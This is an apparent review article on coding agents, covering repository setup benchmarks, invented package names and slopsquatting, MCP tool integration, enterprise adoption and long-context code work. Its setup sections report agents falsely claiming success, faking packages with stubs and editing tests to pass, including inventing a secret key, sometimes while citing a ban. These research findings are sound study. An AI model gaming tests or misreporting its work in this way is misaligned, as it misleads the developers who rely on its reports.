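In one DeployBench task, GPT-5.3-Codex had to set up AdaLoRA, a method for adapting a language model by training relatively few parameters. It installed the project's own library, wrote a small test with a toy model, and reported success when the test passed. The paper's experiment adapts a real language model, which requires another package that the toy test didn't use. When the hidden check ran that experiment, the experiment crashed immediately because the package was missing.

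Wang and colleagues found this pattern often. In 102 of 181 failed runs, the agents ended the run themselves instead of running out of time or steps. They reported success in 60 of these and only partial success in 32. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026), a project report from Uppsala University, cites the study as showing that all 102 failures occurred because agents stopped too early, thinking the setup complete. That overstates the finding, because agents that reported partial success had not taken the job to be finished. Stronger models also made false reports. GPT-5.3-Codex reported success on 12 of the 25 tasks it failed.

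Matter also cites Zhou and colleagues, whose system SetupX successfully prepared 92% of 100 Python repositories, against 73% for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. These figures match the original paper, but every system in that comparison ran on Alibaba's Qwen3.5-plus, so the 73% is a score for Claude Code's harness with another company's model. SetupX also reached 92% with Claude Opus 4.6, but the paper includes no run of Claude Code with a Claude model. Zhou and colleagues graded every system with their own procedure, in which one agent looks for evidence of a faulty setup and another runs commands to check each reported fault. Both agents also used Qwen3.5-plus.

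Zhou and colleagues report that 90% of the repositories prepared by EnvBench's setup agent passed a static check for missing imports, but only 38% passed when the prosecutor tried to import the dependencies. The 38% appears to be the agent's overall score, because the paper puts the weakest tool 54 points behind SetupX's 92%. The prosecutor also runs tests and documented commands, so failed imports may not explain the whole gap. Still, passing a static check is weak evidence that a project works. For each of the three specialized setup tools in the study, the success rate by the tool's own signal was 23 to 52 points higher than the graded result.

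### Invented packages

Models sometimes name a package that does not exist, an error known as package hallucination. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 about 40,000 programming questions each. He checked the packages they named against PyPI and npm, the public registries for Python and JavaScript packages. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the mentions were of packages that did not exist when the model answered. Spracklen and colleagues had put the same questions to 2024 models and found a rate of 3.59% for the best model, with averages of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The one open model in the new test has caught up with the commercial models, which have hardly improved.

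In an attack called slopsquatting, someone registers an invented package name and fills the package with malicious code. All five models had 104 invented names in common, so one registration could reach users of all five. Slopsquatting seems rare so far. People registered 25 of 2,282 invented names within about six months, and at least one of those packages carried malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names under which the registries had already found and removed malware.

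The models Churilov tested answered without tools. An agent that tries to install a nonexistent package gets an error and can correct itself, so most such mistakes should do little harm during setup. But if an attacker has registered the name, the installation succeeds and the malicious code runs. Checking that a package exists is therefore not enough. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) reports that half of the names invented by small local models already exist on PyPI, as low-quality squats or lookalikes.

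Agents also write their own versions of missing packages. Matter built four small repositories that each needed a package the agent had no legitimate way to get, for example because it was on a company's private server. The tests could pass only if the agent faked the package or changed the tests. The agents in Repo2Run and SetupX usually wrote a stub, which has the right function names but does none of the work, and both systems recorded most of these runs as successes. In a modified version of a real project, SetupX's agent invented a secret key, wrote a package that returned it, and edited the test to expect the matching signature. Engineers also write stubs for testing, but a colleague told that the project is ready will expect the real package.

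Even when SetupX's prompt prohibited stand-ins, 15 of 24 runs still produced one, compared with all 16 runs without the rule. Some agents cited the rule shortly before breaking it. One wrote that its fake package was "the expected environment setup, not a test workaround."

Matter then built a minimal agent and tried other remedies on two impossible repositories. Each remedy was tested in 16 runs with Qwen3.5-Plus and 16 with GPT-5.6 Luna. Without a remedy, both models cheated in every run. A tool for reporting problems made no difference on its own, because neither model used it. When Matter combined the tool with an explicit ban and ended the run as soon as the agent filed a report, neither model cheated, and both still set up a third repository that was possible.

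The same combination worked in SetupX once the agent could issue all its actions as proper tool calls. Repo2Run's prompt repeats the instruction to get the tests passing after every step, and the combination worked there only after Matter replaced that prompt. These are small experiments on two models, but they suggest that much of the cheating comes from a harness that gives the agent no acceptable way to finish except passing the tests.

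### Checkpoints, past repairs and independent checks

Li and colleagues' system HerAgent deals with errors that appear late, such as the one in DataHub. It groups commands into blocks that each have one purpose, such as installing a language or the project's dependencies. After each block, it runs a quick check and saves a checkpoint of the container. If the frontend fails because of the wrong Node version, HerAgent can return to the checkpoint just before it installed Node and keep the system packages from the earlier block. Undoing only the last command would leave the wrong version in place, and starting over would mean reinstalling the system packages.

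With GPT-4.1, HerAgent solved 70.4% of the SetupBench repositories, compared with 46.3% for OpenHands. HerAgent again had three tries, and its single runs averaged 58.6%, so its lead may be closer to 12 points than 24.

Rollback to an earlier block probably contributed little to this, since Li and colleagues record only two such cases on SetupBench. Saving repairs mattered far more. When HerAgent fixes a problem in the running container, it also adds the fix to its setup script, then replays the whole script on a clean system at the end. Without this step, the GPT-5.4 score fell from 90.7% to 25.9%, because the final script lacked the fixes. A version that worked command by command but saved its repairs scored 77.8%, at about half the cost of the full system. Cutting the script into eight arbitrary pieces gave only 48.1%.

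Agents can also reuse repairs from other projects, since the same errors keep turning up. EnvPilot starts with 667 entries that a model distilled from records of earlier setups. Each entry gives a problem, an explanation and a command, such as the one that installs the missing file for Rust. EnvPilot searches these entries before any error occurs, using questions about the problems that kind of project is likely to cause. SetupX searches a similar collection when an error occurs, which raised its score from 82% to 92%. The score fell to 81%, no better than with no collection, when Zhou and colleagues mixed in false entries and let the agent use the closest matches without a model reviewing them first.

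Some of the progress comes from using more tokens. EnvAgent divides the work among several agents that scan the repository, plan, write the setup file and diagnose failures. On a benchmark that Cheng and colleagues also named EnvBench, it built an average of 43.5 of 54 environments, compared with 23.5 for Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) and Claude Code on the same models, but it used two to ten times as many tokens.

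The obvious remedy for false reports of success is to have something other than the setup agent check the result. SetupX includes a separate verifier that can run tests but cannot install or change anything. No experiment in the paper removes only the verifier, so its contribution is unknown. It also did not stop SetupX from recording Matter's faked packages as successes. A verifier that mainly checks whether the tests run will accept a stub written to make them pass, so it would also need to check where each package came from.

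The DeployBench checks are stricter because a person wrote each one, knowing which experiment had to run and what files it should produce. A setup agent has no such check for a new project. Wang and colleagues suggest that the agent derive one from the paper and the repository before judging its own work. For AdaLoRA, that would have meant running the paper's own training script for a few steps, which takes minutes and would have exposed the missing package.

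## What does it take to connect an agent to a company's systems?

Even after an agent gets a project running, it cannot see most of what engineers at a company work with. Suppose a company's website has the Django username bug. A customer's complaint becomes a ticket in an issue tracker such as Jira. An engineer searches the logs, which record what the running site does, to find out how many accounts have the problem. An internal wiki lists which team looks after the login page. The finished fix goes through the company's CI pipeline and deployment system, and monitoring software raises an alarm if errors increase on the live site. Access rights determine who may read customer data or release a new version.

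Without access to a company's systems, an agent depends on a person to copy in information and carry out the steps it suggests. Granados (2026), in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, points out that the model also has to guess the state of those systems, which can send the work in the wrong direction for hours.

### The Model Context Protocol

Companies used to need a separate integration for every pair of agent and system, so connecting five agents to 20 systems could require 100 integrations. In November 2024, Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format that developers add once to each agent and once to each system, which reduces the total to 25. According to Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, developers have since built thousands of MCP servers.

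Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the overview of the latest specification from July 2026, defines three roles. The host is the application that runs the agent, so for a coding agent it is the harness. A server is a program that gives access to a system such as Jira. For each server, the host creates a client, which passes messages between the host and the server. The full conversation stays with the host, so the Jira server does not receive what the agent has read in the logs.

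Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) illustrates a tool call with a weather service:

1. The client asks the server for its tools. The server returns a description of each one, with a name (`get_weather`), an explanation in plain English and a list of parameters (here only `location`, a city name or zip code).
2. The host places the descriptions in the model's context window.
3. The model outputs the tool's name and the argument "New York", and the client sends them to the server.
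4. The server returns the weather, 72°F and partly cloudy, and the host adds it to the conversation.

If a call fails because of a bad argument, such as a departure date in the past, the server returns an explanation that the model can use to correct the call.

A Jira server works the same way, with tools for searching, creating and editing tickets. It may offer different tools depending on the access rights sent with a request, so an agent that can only read tickets need not see the editing tool. The specification also recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. But MCP only standardizes the messages, so somebody at the company still has to run the server, give the agent an account and decide what that account may do.

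### What a long list of tools costs

The descriptions of an agent's tools take up space in its context window. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives figures for five servers: the code-hosting site GitHub, the chat service Slack, and three services for logs and monitoring. Together they offer 58 tools, whose descriptions take about 55,000 tokens. They fill about 28% of a 200,000-token window before the agent has read its task. Jira adds 17,000 tokens, which brings the share to 36%.

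Tool descriptions vary a lot in length. Slack's average about 1,900 tokens and GitHub's about 740. *GatewayBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) added 1,500 tools from real MCP servers, which took about 225,000 tokens, or 150 each. A thousand tools would fill three quarters of a 200,000-token window at 150 tokens each, and nearly five such windows at 950 each.

A larger context window makes room for more tools, but their descriptions count as input again on every turn, like the rest of the conversation. Over fifty turns, 55,000 tokens of descriptions add up to 2.75 million. Caching can make the repeated text cheaper, and the specification recommends that servers list their tools in a fixed order so that caching works.

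Tool results take up space in the model's context too. In one of Anthropic's examples, an agent fetches the transcript of a two-hour sales meeting from Google Drive and attaches it to a customer's record in Salesforce, a sales system. The model reads the whole transcript when the first call returns it, then writes it out again as an argument to the second call, which can add 50,000 tokens.

### Choosing among many tools

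Long lists also make it harder to pick the right tool, at least for small models. In *HumanMCP* (2026), three small models each lost about 10 percentage points of accuracy when the list grew from 10 tools to 100. *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* (2026) reports a drop from 67.7% to 50.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, an older open model, as the list grew from 15 tools to 120. According to Anthropic's documentation, *Tool search tool*, Claude chooses tools less accurately once it has more than 30 to 50 of them.

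The usual remedy is to load tools on demand. The agent starts with a search tool, looks for something like "GitHub", and receives only the few descriptions that match. Zheng and colleagues compared the two approaches on 150 tasks in customer management, finance and travel. They tested seven gateways, which are programs that collect the tools of many servers behind one connection. Four of the gateways load every description at the start, and three let the agent search. The table gives the average share of tasks solved as the researchers added tools that had nothing to do with the task:

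| Model and method | No added tools | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, all tools loaded | 75.3% | 75.0% | 72.0% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.1, tools on demand | 47.5% | 41.1% | 42.9% | 42.0% |
| GPT-5.4, all tools loaded | 87.2% | 87.2% | 86.7% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.4, tools on demand | 85.1% | 86.0% | 85.8% | 85.6% |

GPT-5.4 lost only about four points with 1,500 extra tools in its context, and none when it searched for tools instead. GPT-5.1 was bad at searching, and with one gateway it failed to follow the search steps and called tools that did not exist. Replacing the harness raised GPT-5.1's average score with on-demand tools from 47.5% to 71.8%, so the harness was also part of the problem.

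For GPT-5.4, the stronger argument for loading tools on demand is that it uses fewer tokens. With 1,500 added tools, the model used 233,300 tokens per turn when the gateway loaded every tool and 12,600 when the gateway searched for them. Each result comes from a single run, so differences of two or three points mean little. The experiment may also understate the loss of accuracy in a real company, because the researchers removed any added tools related to the task. Anthropic reports that models most often make mistakes when choosing between similar tools, such as `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`. In its internal tests on large tool collections, searching for tools raised accuracy from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for the newer Opus 4.5. Anthropic's software for agents now loads tools on demand by default, according to its guide *Tool search*.

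### Calling tools from code

Long tool results take up space in the context window even when the harness loads fewer tool descriptions. To keep them out, the harness can present each tool as a function and let the model write a script that calls it. Suppose a manager asks which members of a 20-person team went over their travel budget. With ordinary calls, the model requests each person's expenses separately, receives more than 2,000 expense items, and has to add them up itself. A script can fetch and sum the same items outside the context window and return only two or three names.

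In *Beyond Plain MCP*, Rai (2026) tested this on a simulated company with 42 tools, including ones for tickets, logs and deployments. Three small open models each attempted 119 tasks. Rai chose the main analysis before the test runs began. In one setup, a second model first picked out the relevant tools.

| Setup | Qwen3.8 | Gemma 4 | Nemotron 3 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tools, ordinary calls | 85.7% | 86.6% | 36.1% |
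| Preselected tools, ordinary calls | 82.4% | 86.6% | 56.3% |
| Tools called from code | 99.2% | 89.1% | 55.5% |
| Called from code, return values not described | 97.5% | 66.4% | 16.0% |

Calling tools from code used 70 to 90% fewer tokens than ordinary calls with all 42 tools available. It also removed nearly all of Qwen's failures. Shortening the list of tools did not help Qwen, so it could apparently find the right tool among 42 but made mistakes when it had to pass data between calls itself. Gemma's gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

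The last row matters for companies that write their own servers. To write a working script, a model needs to know the format of the data the script will receive. Without that information, Gemma and Nemotron did worse with scripts than with ordinary calls. MCP lets a server describe its return values but does not require it to.

Running a model's scripts also requires a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the code can do. Coding agents usually have one already, and they may not need MCP. In *Code execution with MCP*, a blog post on Anthropic's article, the developer Willison (2025) prefers to give them ordinary command-line programs. This is consistent with the strong results of agents that have only a shell. The number of tools now looks like a manageable engineering problem for capable models.

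### CI failures, deployment and incidents

Access to a company's systems helps only if the agent can do the work there. *CI-Repair-Bench* (Muna, Rafi and Chen, 2026) collects 567 real CI failures from 103 Python projects. The AI receives the repository and the log of the failed run, and may change dependency lists and CI settings as well as code. GitHub then reruns the workflow, and a repair counts only if every job passes. The best of four models repaired 18.9% of the failures. The models often fixed formatting violations but rarely fixed problems with dependencies, environments or the workflow itself.

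The low score is partly due to the method. Muna and colleagues used a fixed series of steps that produced one patch per failure, so the model, unlike a coding agent, could not see the result of the rerun and try again.

Finding the cause of a CI failure seems easier than repairing it. *LLM-Augmented Release Intelligence* (2026) describes LogSage, a system at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, that reached over 98% precision in identifying the causes of 367 failures. The comparison with repair is only rough, because precision is the share of the system's diagnoses that were right, which leaves out failures it didn't diagnose, and because the two sets of failures differ.

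Many failures have causes outside the repository. *Using Large Language Models to Support Automation of Failure Management* (2026), a study of SAP's database HANA, found that errors triggered by remote services were the most common cause, and changing the code can't restore a service that is down. Records of earlier failures improved the model's proposed solutions more than any other information, which is a good reason to connect an agent to them. Because some failures recur often, the study recommends trying simple automatic remedies first and calling the model only if those don't work.

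Operations work also includes repairing applications while people are using them. In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) run real open-source applications on Kubernetes, a system that manages containers across many machines. They introduce a fault, keep simulated traffic flowing and ask the agent to restore service. The best configuration succeeded 64.3% of the time in October 2026, far below the 97% on SWE-bench Verified. Some agents misdiagnosed the fault, repaired only part of it or broke something else. Refusals on cybersecurity grounds also affected some models' scores. The benchmark has only 20 tasks, too few for a precise estimate.

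Few benchmarks test agents on a company's systems because those systems are hard to reproduce. *DevOps-Gym* (2026) has 54 tasks on building software, 34 on monitoring and 18 that chain several stages together. It leaves out infrastructure and CI/CD automation because, according to *FDE-Bench* (2026), that work depends on outside systems that keep changing, such as cloud services. *FDE-Bench* partly fills this gap with 136 tasks in which an agent configures a deployment and the grader rebuilds it to check the result. Mistakes in these tasks still don't affect customers, whereas an agent that practises on a company's live systems could cause an outage.

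### Missing connections at one company

Product owners decide what a development team should build and write it down as tickets. For *Faster than the Team, Faster than the Customer*, Steghöfer (2026) interviewed eight product owners who actively used AI at XITASO, a German software company with 240 employees, between December 2025 and April 2026. Their most persistent frustration, shared by nearly all of them, was that their AI tools were not connected to the other systems they used. One complained that "context must be rebuilt from scratch every time."

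In the April round, another product owner had connected Claude Code to the project's Jira board and repository through MCP. This made it possible to check whether a requirement was feasible in the existing code without waiting to meet with the developers. Nobody in the first round had described such a setup. Even this product owner's AI tools did not yet receive information from the build system or logs.

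Steghöfer concludes that integration, rather than the capability of the tools, determines whether AI saves time. The interviews are better evidence of the frustration than of this conclusion. Product owners reported that AI cut the time to evaluate a public tender from four hours to 30 minutes, and to convert a spreadsheet into tickets from eight hours to two. Both tasks involved turning loose documents into structured ones. The tender tool is poorly connected, since people still upload descriptions of past projects by hand, so its success is little evidence of the value of integration. The sample is also small and comes from one company, where Steghöfer is head of research.

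### Permission, compliance and responsibility

Some connections were missing at XITASO for organisational or legal reasons, not technical ones, so a more capable model would not fix them. Microsoft's Copilot assistant can connect to Azure DevOps, where one customer kept its tickets, but the customer had not switched the connection on. The product owner on that project also lacked the licence that would let Copilot read the customer's documents. Other customers refused to connect an AI tool for legal reasons, and some prohibit AI altogether.

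In *Agentic AI in Industry*, Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) found a similar mix of obstacles when they interviewed 16 practitioners from 12 companies. They rated each company's most advanced regular use of AI from 0 (employees use AI on their own initiative) to 5 (agents monitor and repair software by themselves). Seven companies were at level 1, where AI assists people with tasks such as writing and explaining code. Four were at level 2, where agents have narrow jobs such as reviewing code or analysing logs, and one was at level 3, where several agents share a larger job. The researchers recruited through professional networks and mostly reached people who already knew about AI, so the average company may be further behind.

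In four of the companies, experimental agents could do more than the companies used them for. Two of the barriers were mainly technical. Information was scattered across systems that different teams maintained, and models performed poorly on companies' own programming languages and packages. One practitioner called comparisons with human developers unfair because "the agents do not have all the information."

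Compliance was a separate barrier. A company in a safety-regulated field had built agents that assess the risks of malfunctions in its product. To use a tool for safety work, the company must document the limits of the tool's behaviour, and it could not do this for agents whose output varies from run to run. Other companies could not let confidential data leave their premises, so they often ran smaller models on their own machines, and practitioners found these models less capable. Connecting agents was easier for the level 3 company, which did most of its work on a single cloud platform and had little old software.

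Somebody also has to be responsible for what an agent does. All the level 2 companies had people check the agents' output, and one required two reviewers for code. *GenAI for Systems* (Tschand, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 275 papers, concludes that adoption depends more on having ways to check AI's work than on what models can do. This fits the interviews, since the companies' agents mostly worked close to code, where compilers and tests catch some errors. The survey's conclusion does not explain why a customer leaves an available connection switched off.

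Checking an agent's work can take more code than connecting the agent to a company's systems. *Closed-Loop Autonomous Software Development via Jira-Integrated Backlog Orchestration* (Calboreanu, 2026) is one developer's account of his own system, in which Claude works through about 1,600 backlog items. Claude reaches Jira through up to six MCP tools, but the system around it has about 12,700 lines of Python and 6,900 lines of prompts. The largest component Calboreanu lists, at 5,142 lines, checks that changes compile, pass their tests and work with the rest of the software. Other parts prevent two agents from taking the same ticket and decide when to involve a person, who must review any change of more than 200 lines. Of ten security tickets, the system completed six on its own, two needed repairs by hand, and two ended with a policy decision.

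## Why is a large codebase harder than a small one?

An agent that can run a project and access the systems around it still has to understand the code, and a large codebase does not fit into a context window. Google's *Understand and count tokens* equates one token with about four characters for Gemini models. If a line of code averages 40 characters, including indentation, it takes about 10 tokens. The real figure varies with the programming language and the model, but a large codebase would still not fit if this estimate were off by a factor of two.

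| Codebase | Lines | Tokens | Windows of 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average SWE-bench repository | 438,000 | 4.4 million | 4.4 |
| A project of a million lines | 1 million | 10 million | 10 |
| Google's largest repository | over 1 billion | over 10 billion | over 10,000 |

Leading models now have context windows of about a million tokens, which hold roughly 100,000 lines of code. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000 tokens, of which up to 922,000 can be input. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists 1 million for that model and for Opus 5, and AI Toolbox, a third-party guide, gives 1,048,576 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

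Two startups advertise much larger context windows. SiliconANGLE's *Refiant goes where rivals only promised with a 10 million-token AI model* (2026) reports the company's claim that its model can take in an entire enterprise codebase at once. Feedbagel, a news digest, reports a window of 12 million tokens from a company named Subquadratic. That would hold 1.2 million lines of code, so Google's codebase, which Gu and colleagues put at over a billion lines, would need more than 800 such windows.

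Filling a context window is also expensive. At Anthropic's prices for Fable 5.1, putting a million tokens into the cache costs $12.50 and rereading them costs 25 cents a turn, so a fifty-turn task would cost about $25, not counting the model's output. By comparison, DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged ten cents a task on SWE-bench Verified.

Agents can work in large codebases because they read very little of the code. Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol a shell and the SWE-bench Verified tasks. It solved 84.4% of them, and in the median task its conversation never exceeded 18,000 tokens, about 0.4% of the size of an average SWE-bench repository. So size alone doesn't stop an agent from fixing a bug. But the agent still has to find the relevant code through search and retrieval, and it has to know how the rest of the code depends on the part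 it changes.

### Accuracy on long inputs

Even if the whole codebase fits in a model's input, the model may use a long input less well than a short one. *AOCI* (2026) summarizes a study of 18 models in which accuracy fell as the input grew, an effect called context rot. It also summarizes later work that found the same effect even when the input contained everything the model needed. Code may be especially prone to this because much of it consists of imports, formatting and boilerplate, which lengthen the input but reveal little about the design.

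LongCodeBench measures how context length affects models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions about repository files, which total between 32,000 and 1 million tokens. According to *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models* (2026), accuracy did not rise steadily with more context, and some models got much worse beyond a certain length. The models compared included GPT-4o, which is now several generations old.

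Newer models have reduced the problem but not removed it. Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* reports that Opus 4.6 scored 78.3% at a million tokens on MRCR v2, a test in which a model must pick out one of several nearly identical passages from a long conversation. That was the best result of any leading model in March 2026, but the model still made many errors on a task that requires no reasoning about how code works. Anthropic has since said that Fable 5 stays focused across millions of tokens, though this is the company's description of its own product.

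The more useful comparison for coding agents is between reading everything and reading selectively. Belcak and colleagues ran seven long-input tests both ways, giving the model either the full text or files that it could search and read in pieces with shell commands. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1.0 to 30.9 points higher when it read selectively. Claude Opus 4.5 scored between 0.4 points lower and 40.0 points higher.

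The largest gains probably overstate the effect, because some inputs were longer than the models' context windows, especially Opus 4.5's window of 200,000 tokens. Most of the material was also prose, although one test, LongBench v2, includes questions about code repositories. Even so, having the full text in its context window did not improve GPT-5.6 Sol's results on any of the seven tests. A window of ten million tokens might therefore help less than one would expect from its size.

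### What no single file contains

The two faulty patterns behind the Django username bug are in one file, but their effects depend on code elsewhere. The code that compares a username with a pattern is in another file, in a general class that both checkers inherit from. A website's user class, which is named in the site's settings, determines which checker it uses. Django's sign-up form runs the check, but `create_user`, the function that scripts usually call to add accounts, does not. So even after the fix, a script that imports accounts could store a name ending in a line break. A program that exports usernames to a text file, one per line, would also rely on usernames having no line breaks, though its code would not refer to Django's checker.

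An agent that read only the first file would fix the reported bug but miss the import script and the export. The number of possible relations also grows faster than the code. Among n files, n(n − 1)/2 pairs could depend on each other, which is 4,950 pairs for 100 files and about 50 million for 10,000. Nearly all of these pairs are unrelated, but an agent has to find the ones that matter.

Conventions can be harder still, because they are often unwritten. The models that added only a reader for Astropy's new file format broke no stated rule. In another case that Gu and colleagues cite, a model had to complete a test named `test_case_convert_camel_to_snake`. It inferred that the function under test was `convert_camel_to_snake`, a sensible name, but the rest of the codebase uses `camel_to_snake`.

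The reasons for a design may be missing from the codebase. For example, a five-second pause before a payment request looks wasteful to anyone who doesn't know that the bank rejects faster requests. If the engineer who added the pause left no comment, a model with a context window large enough for the whole codebase could read every line and still not learn why the pause is there. Somebody has to ask a colleague, or remove the pause and see what happens.

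### Semantic understanding and how to test it

Gu and colleagues call the knowledge that lets an engineer work in such a codebase "semantic understanding". It covers how the parts fit together, where each thing is implemented, how the algorithms work, and which conditions always hold at a given point in the program (for example, that a list is sorted when a certain function receives it). In their example, an engineer who has to speed up a database query must find every piece of the algorithm, understand it well enough to see what makes it slow, and replace it with a faster version without breaking the code that depends on it.

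They give three reasons why models lacked this understanding in 2025. The relations between parts of a codebase are intricate. Codebases contain custom algorithms that may never have appeared in the training data. And most of the models' training on code involved writing it, with comparatively little on other tasks such as explaining it or predicting what it does.

Researchers mostly test semantic understanding by asking models questions about repositories. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey, describes CoreQA, which takes its questions from GitHub discussions, and LongCodeU, which tests separately whether a model can recognize units of code, understand a single unit and understand how units relate. LongCodeQA, the question-answering part of LongCodeBench, has 443 four-option questions about 98 Python repositories. *Can Vision-Language Models Handle Long-Context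 Code?* (2026) says that an automated process derived these questions from resolved issues and dropped any that models could answer without seeing the repository.

*RepoReasoner* (2026) tests whether a model understands code separately from whether it can find it. The model must predict the output of code that spans several files, and in one condition it receives exactly the code it needs, about 10,000 tokens. The best model tested, DeepSeek-R1 from early 2025, was right 69.1% of the time. Neither a failed search nor a very long input can explain its errors.

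This result probably no longer holds for newer models. Recent reasoning models make few mistakes on CRUXEval, the similar test with very short functions, and the best agents fix nearly all the bugs in SWE-bench Verified while finding the files themselves. Models can evidently use the right code once they have it, at least for small changes.

None of the question-based tests covers the reasons behind code, such as why a pause is there, or which of two working solutions a project's developers would prefer. The answers to issue-based questions are in the code, and a model can get about a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing. Tasks that require changes across a codebase test a model's grasp of these reasons and preferences more directly.

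### Replacing the history with a summary

An agent reads a codebase in pieces, so its harness has to select which pieces stay in the context window. Most of what accumulates there is tool output, such as printed files and test logs. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) found that this output made up about 84% of the tokens in an average turn.

The usual remedy is compaction. When the conversation reaches a set length, the harness has a model summarize it, then starts a new conversation with the original task and the summary. A simpler method keeps the agent's own reasoning and commands but replaces each tool output older than, say, ten turns with a short note that the harness has omitted it. The table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved in experiments by Lindenbauer and colleagues (first three rows) and by Belcak and colleagues (last two rows).

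| Model | Full history | Old outputs hidden | Summary when history gets long | Summary after every action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4% | 54.8% | 53.8% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8% | 35.6% | 36.0% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 40.4% | 36.4% | 31.4% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.0% | – | 74.8% | 70.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4% | – | 88.8% | 82.4% |

Hiding old outputs worked about as well as summarizing them, and both methods roughly halved the cost for Qwen3-Coder, from $1.29 a task to $0.61 and $0.64. Only Gemini with reasoning did clearly worse, dropping nine points with summaries.

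The newer models show no such loss. The 74.8% and 88.8% are the best of four settings, so they slightly overstate how well compaction works. But across all six of Belcak and colleagues' tests of long tasks, with 22 settings for each model, neither model's score fell by more than 3.7 points in any setting. GPT-5.6 Sol lost only 2.0 points on SWE-bench Verified when it kept nothing but a summary from one action to the next.

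Belcak and colleagues estimate that compaction makes these long tasks 2.2 to 8.8 times cheaper, assuming that prices follow hardware costs. On rented servers, three open models cost 3.6 to 7 times as much per generated token with a 256,000-token window as with a 16,000-token one. Actual prices follow these costs only loosely. Willison (2026) noted in March that OpenAI and Google charged extra for very long prompts, while Anthropic had just stopped doing so.

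*CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a stricter test, found much larger losses. It used 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts. The researchers stopped a successful run partway, had one of twelve models summarize the history in a tenth of its length, and let the agent continue with only as many actions as the original run had left. The agent finished 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best of the twelve.

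The 96 coding tasks went better, at about 74% on average, and Chen and colleagues show why. They also restarted the agent with no summary at all, either in the half-changed repository or in the original one:

| What the agent had | Stopped at 25% | At 50% | At 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code, no summary | 48.5% | 35.5% | 15.6% |
| Changed code, no summary | 66.7% | 58.1% | 71.9% |
| Changed code and a summary | 64.0% | 72.7% | 86.1% |

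The files a coding agent has edited preserve much of its progress, even if a summary omits it. Early in a task, the summary added nothing, but later it added about 14 points, presumably because it recorded what the code could not, such as ideas the agent had tried and rejected. When a summary left out progress, agents tended to repeat work until they ran out of actions, and they tended to stop too early if it presented a guess as fact.

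The two studies disagree less than they seem to. The coding histories in CompAct-Bench averaged only 2,300 to 5,500 tokens before compaction, so a summary had to fit into a few hundred. A real harness would not compact such a short conversation, and it would usually let the agent take a few extra steps to look something up again. Compaction seems to take few resources and be fairly safe under normal conditions, but results get worse when the summary is very short or the agent has no spare steps. Training may also help. In *CompactionRL* (2026), it cut the share of summaries that a model judged poor from 22.2% to 11.9%.

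Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, warns that if a manager drops a feature halfway through a project, the summary may preserve the original plan better than the correction. The agent then builds the wrong thing and reports success. These benchmarks hardly test for this problem, because their tasks do not change along the way. Thoughtworks advises writing every such decision into a file, which fits the finding that whatever is on disk survives.

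### Subagents

A subagent keeps clutter out of the main conversation by doing the reading in its own context window. In Thoughtworks' example, a project forbids storing login tokens in browser storage that scripts can read. The agent learns the rule at the start, then reads a security guide, several source files and a test log. By the time it adds a "remember me" box, the rule is far back in the conversation, and the agent breaks it. If a subagent does the reading, the main agent receives only the conclusion and the name of the function to reuse.

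Exploring the code with a subagent can save many tokens. Suppose an agent explores for ten turns that each add 3,000 tokens, then works for another forty turns. The exploration uses 3,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 10), or 165,000 tokens. If the results stay in the main conversation, the model rereads 30,000 tokens on each of the forty later turns, which adds 1.2 million. If a subagent explores instead and returns 500 tokens, rereading them adds only 20,000.

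Experiments have not shown this saving so clearly. GPT-5 used far more tokens with Garg and Huang's debugging subagent than without it, because the subagent did work that the main agent would otherwise have skipped. That experiment did not test a subagent that only reads code. A subagent's report, like a summary, can also omit or distort things. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a model that can coordinate more than a thousand subagents and work across large repositories. This shows how far the method now scales, but there is no comparison with a single agent using the same number of tokens.

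### Instruction files

Unwritten conventions are easy to miss, so many projects now record them for agents in a file named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. The file describes the repository, the commands for building and testing it, and the rules to follow. The harness loads it at the start of every session. More than 60,000 public repositories have one.

In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested these files with four agents on 300 SWE-bench tasks and on 138 new tasks from 12 less familiar repositories whose developers had written their own. Compared with having no file, files generated by the agents lowered the success rate by 0.5% on the first set and 2% on the second, while files written by developers raised it by 2.4%. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. Costs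 rose by more than 20% on average because agents followed the instructions and so explored and tested more. Overviews of the repository, which model companies recommend, did not help.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, tested the same question with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, over 288 runs. Claude Code solved 53.3% of its tasks without a context file and 55.6% with one, while Codex solved 58.8% without and 56.9% with. The experiment used only 17 tasks, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Khatri calculates that detecting a ten-point difference would take 120 to 200 tasks.

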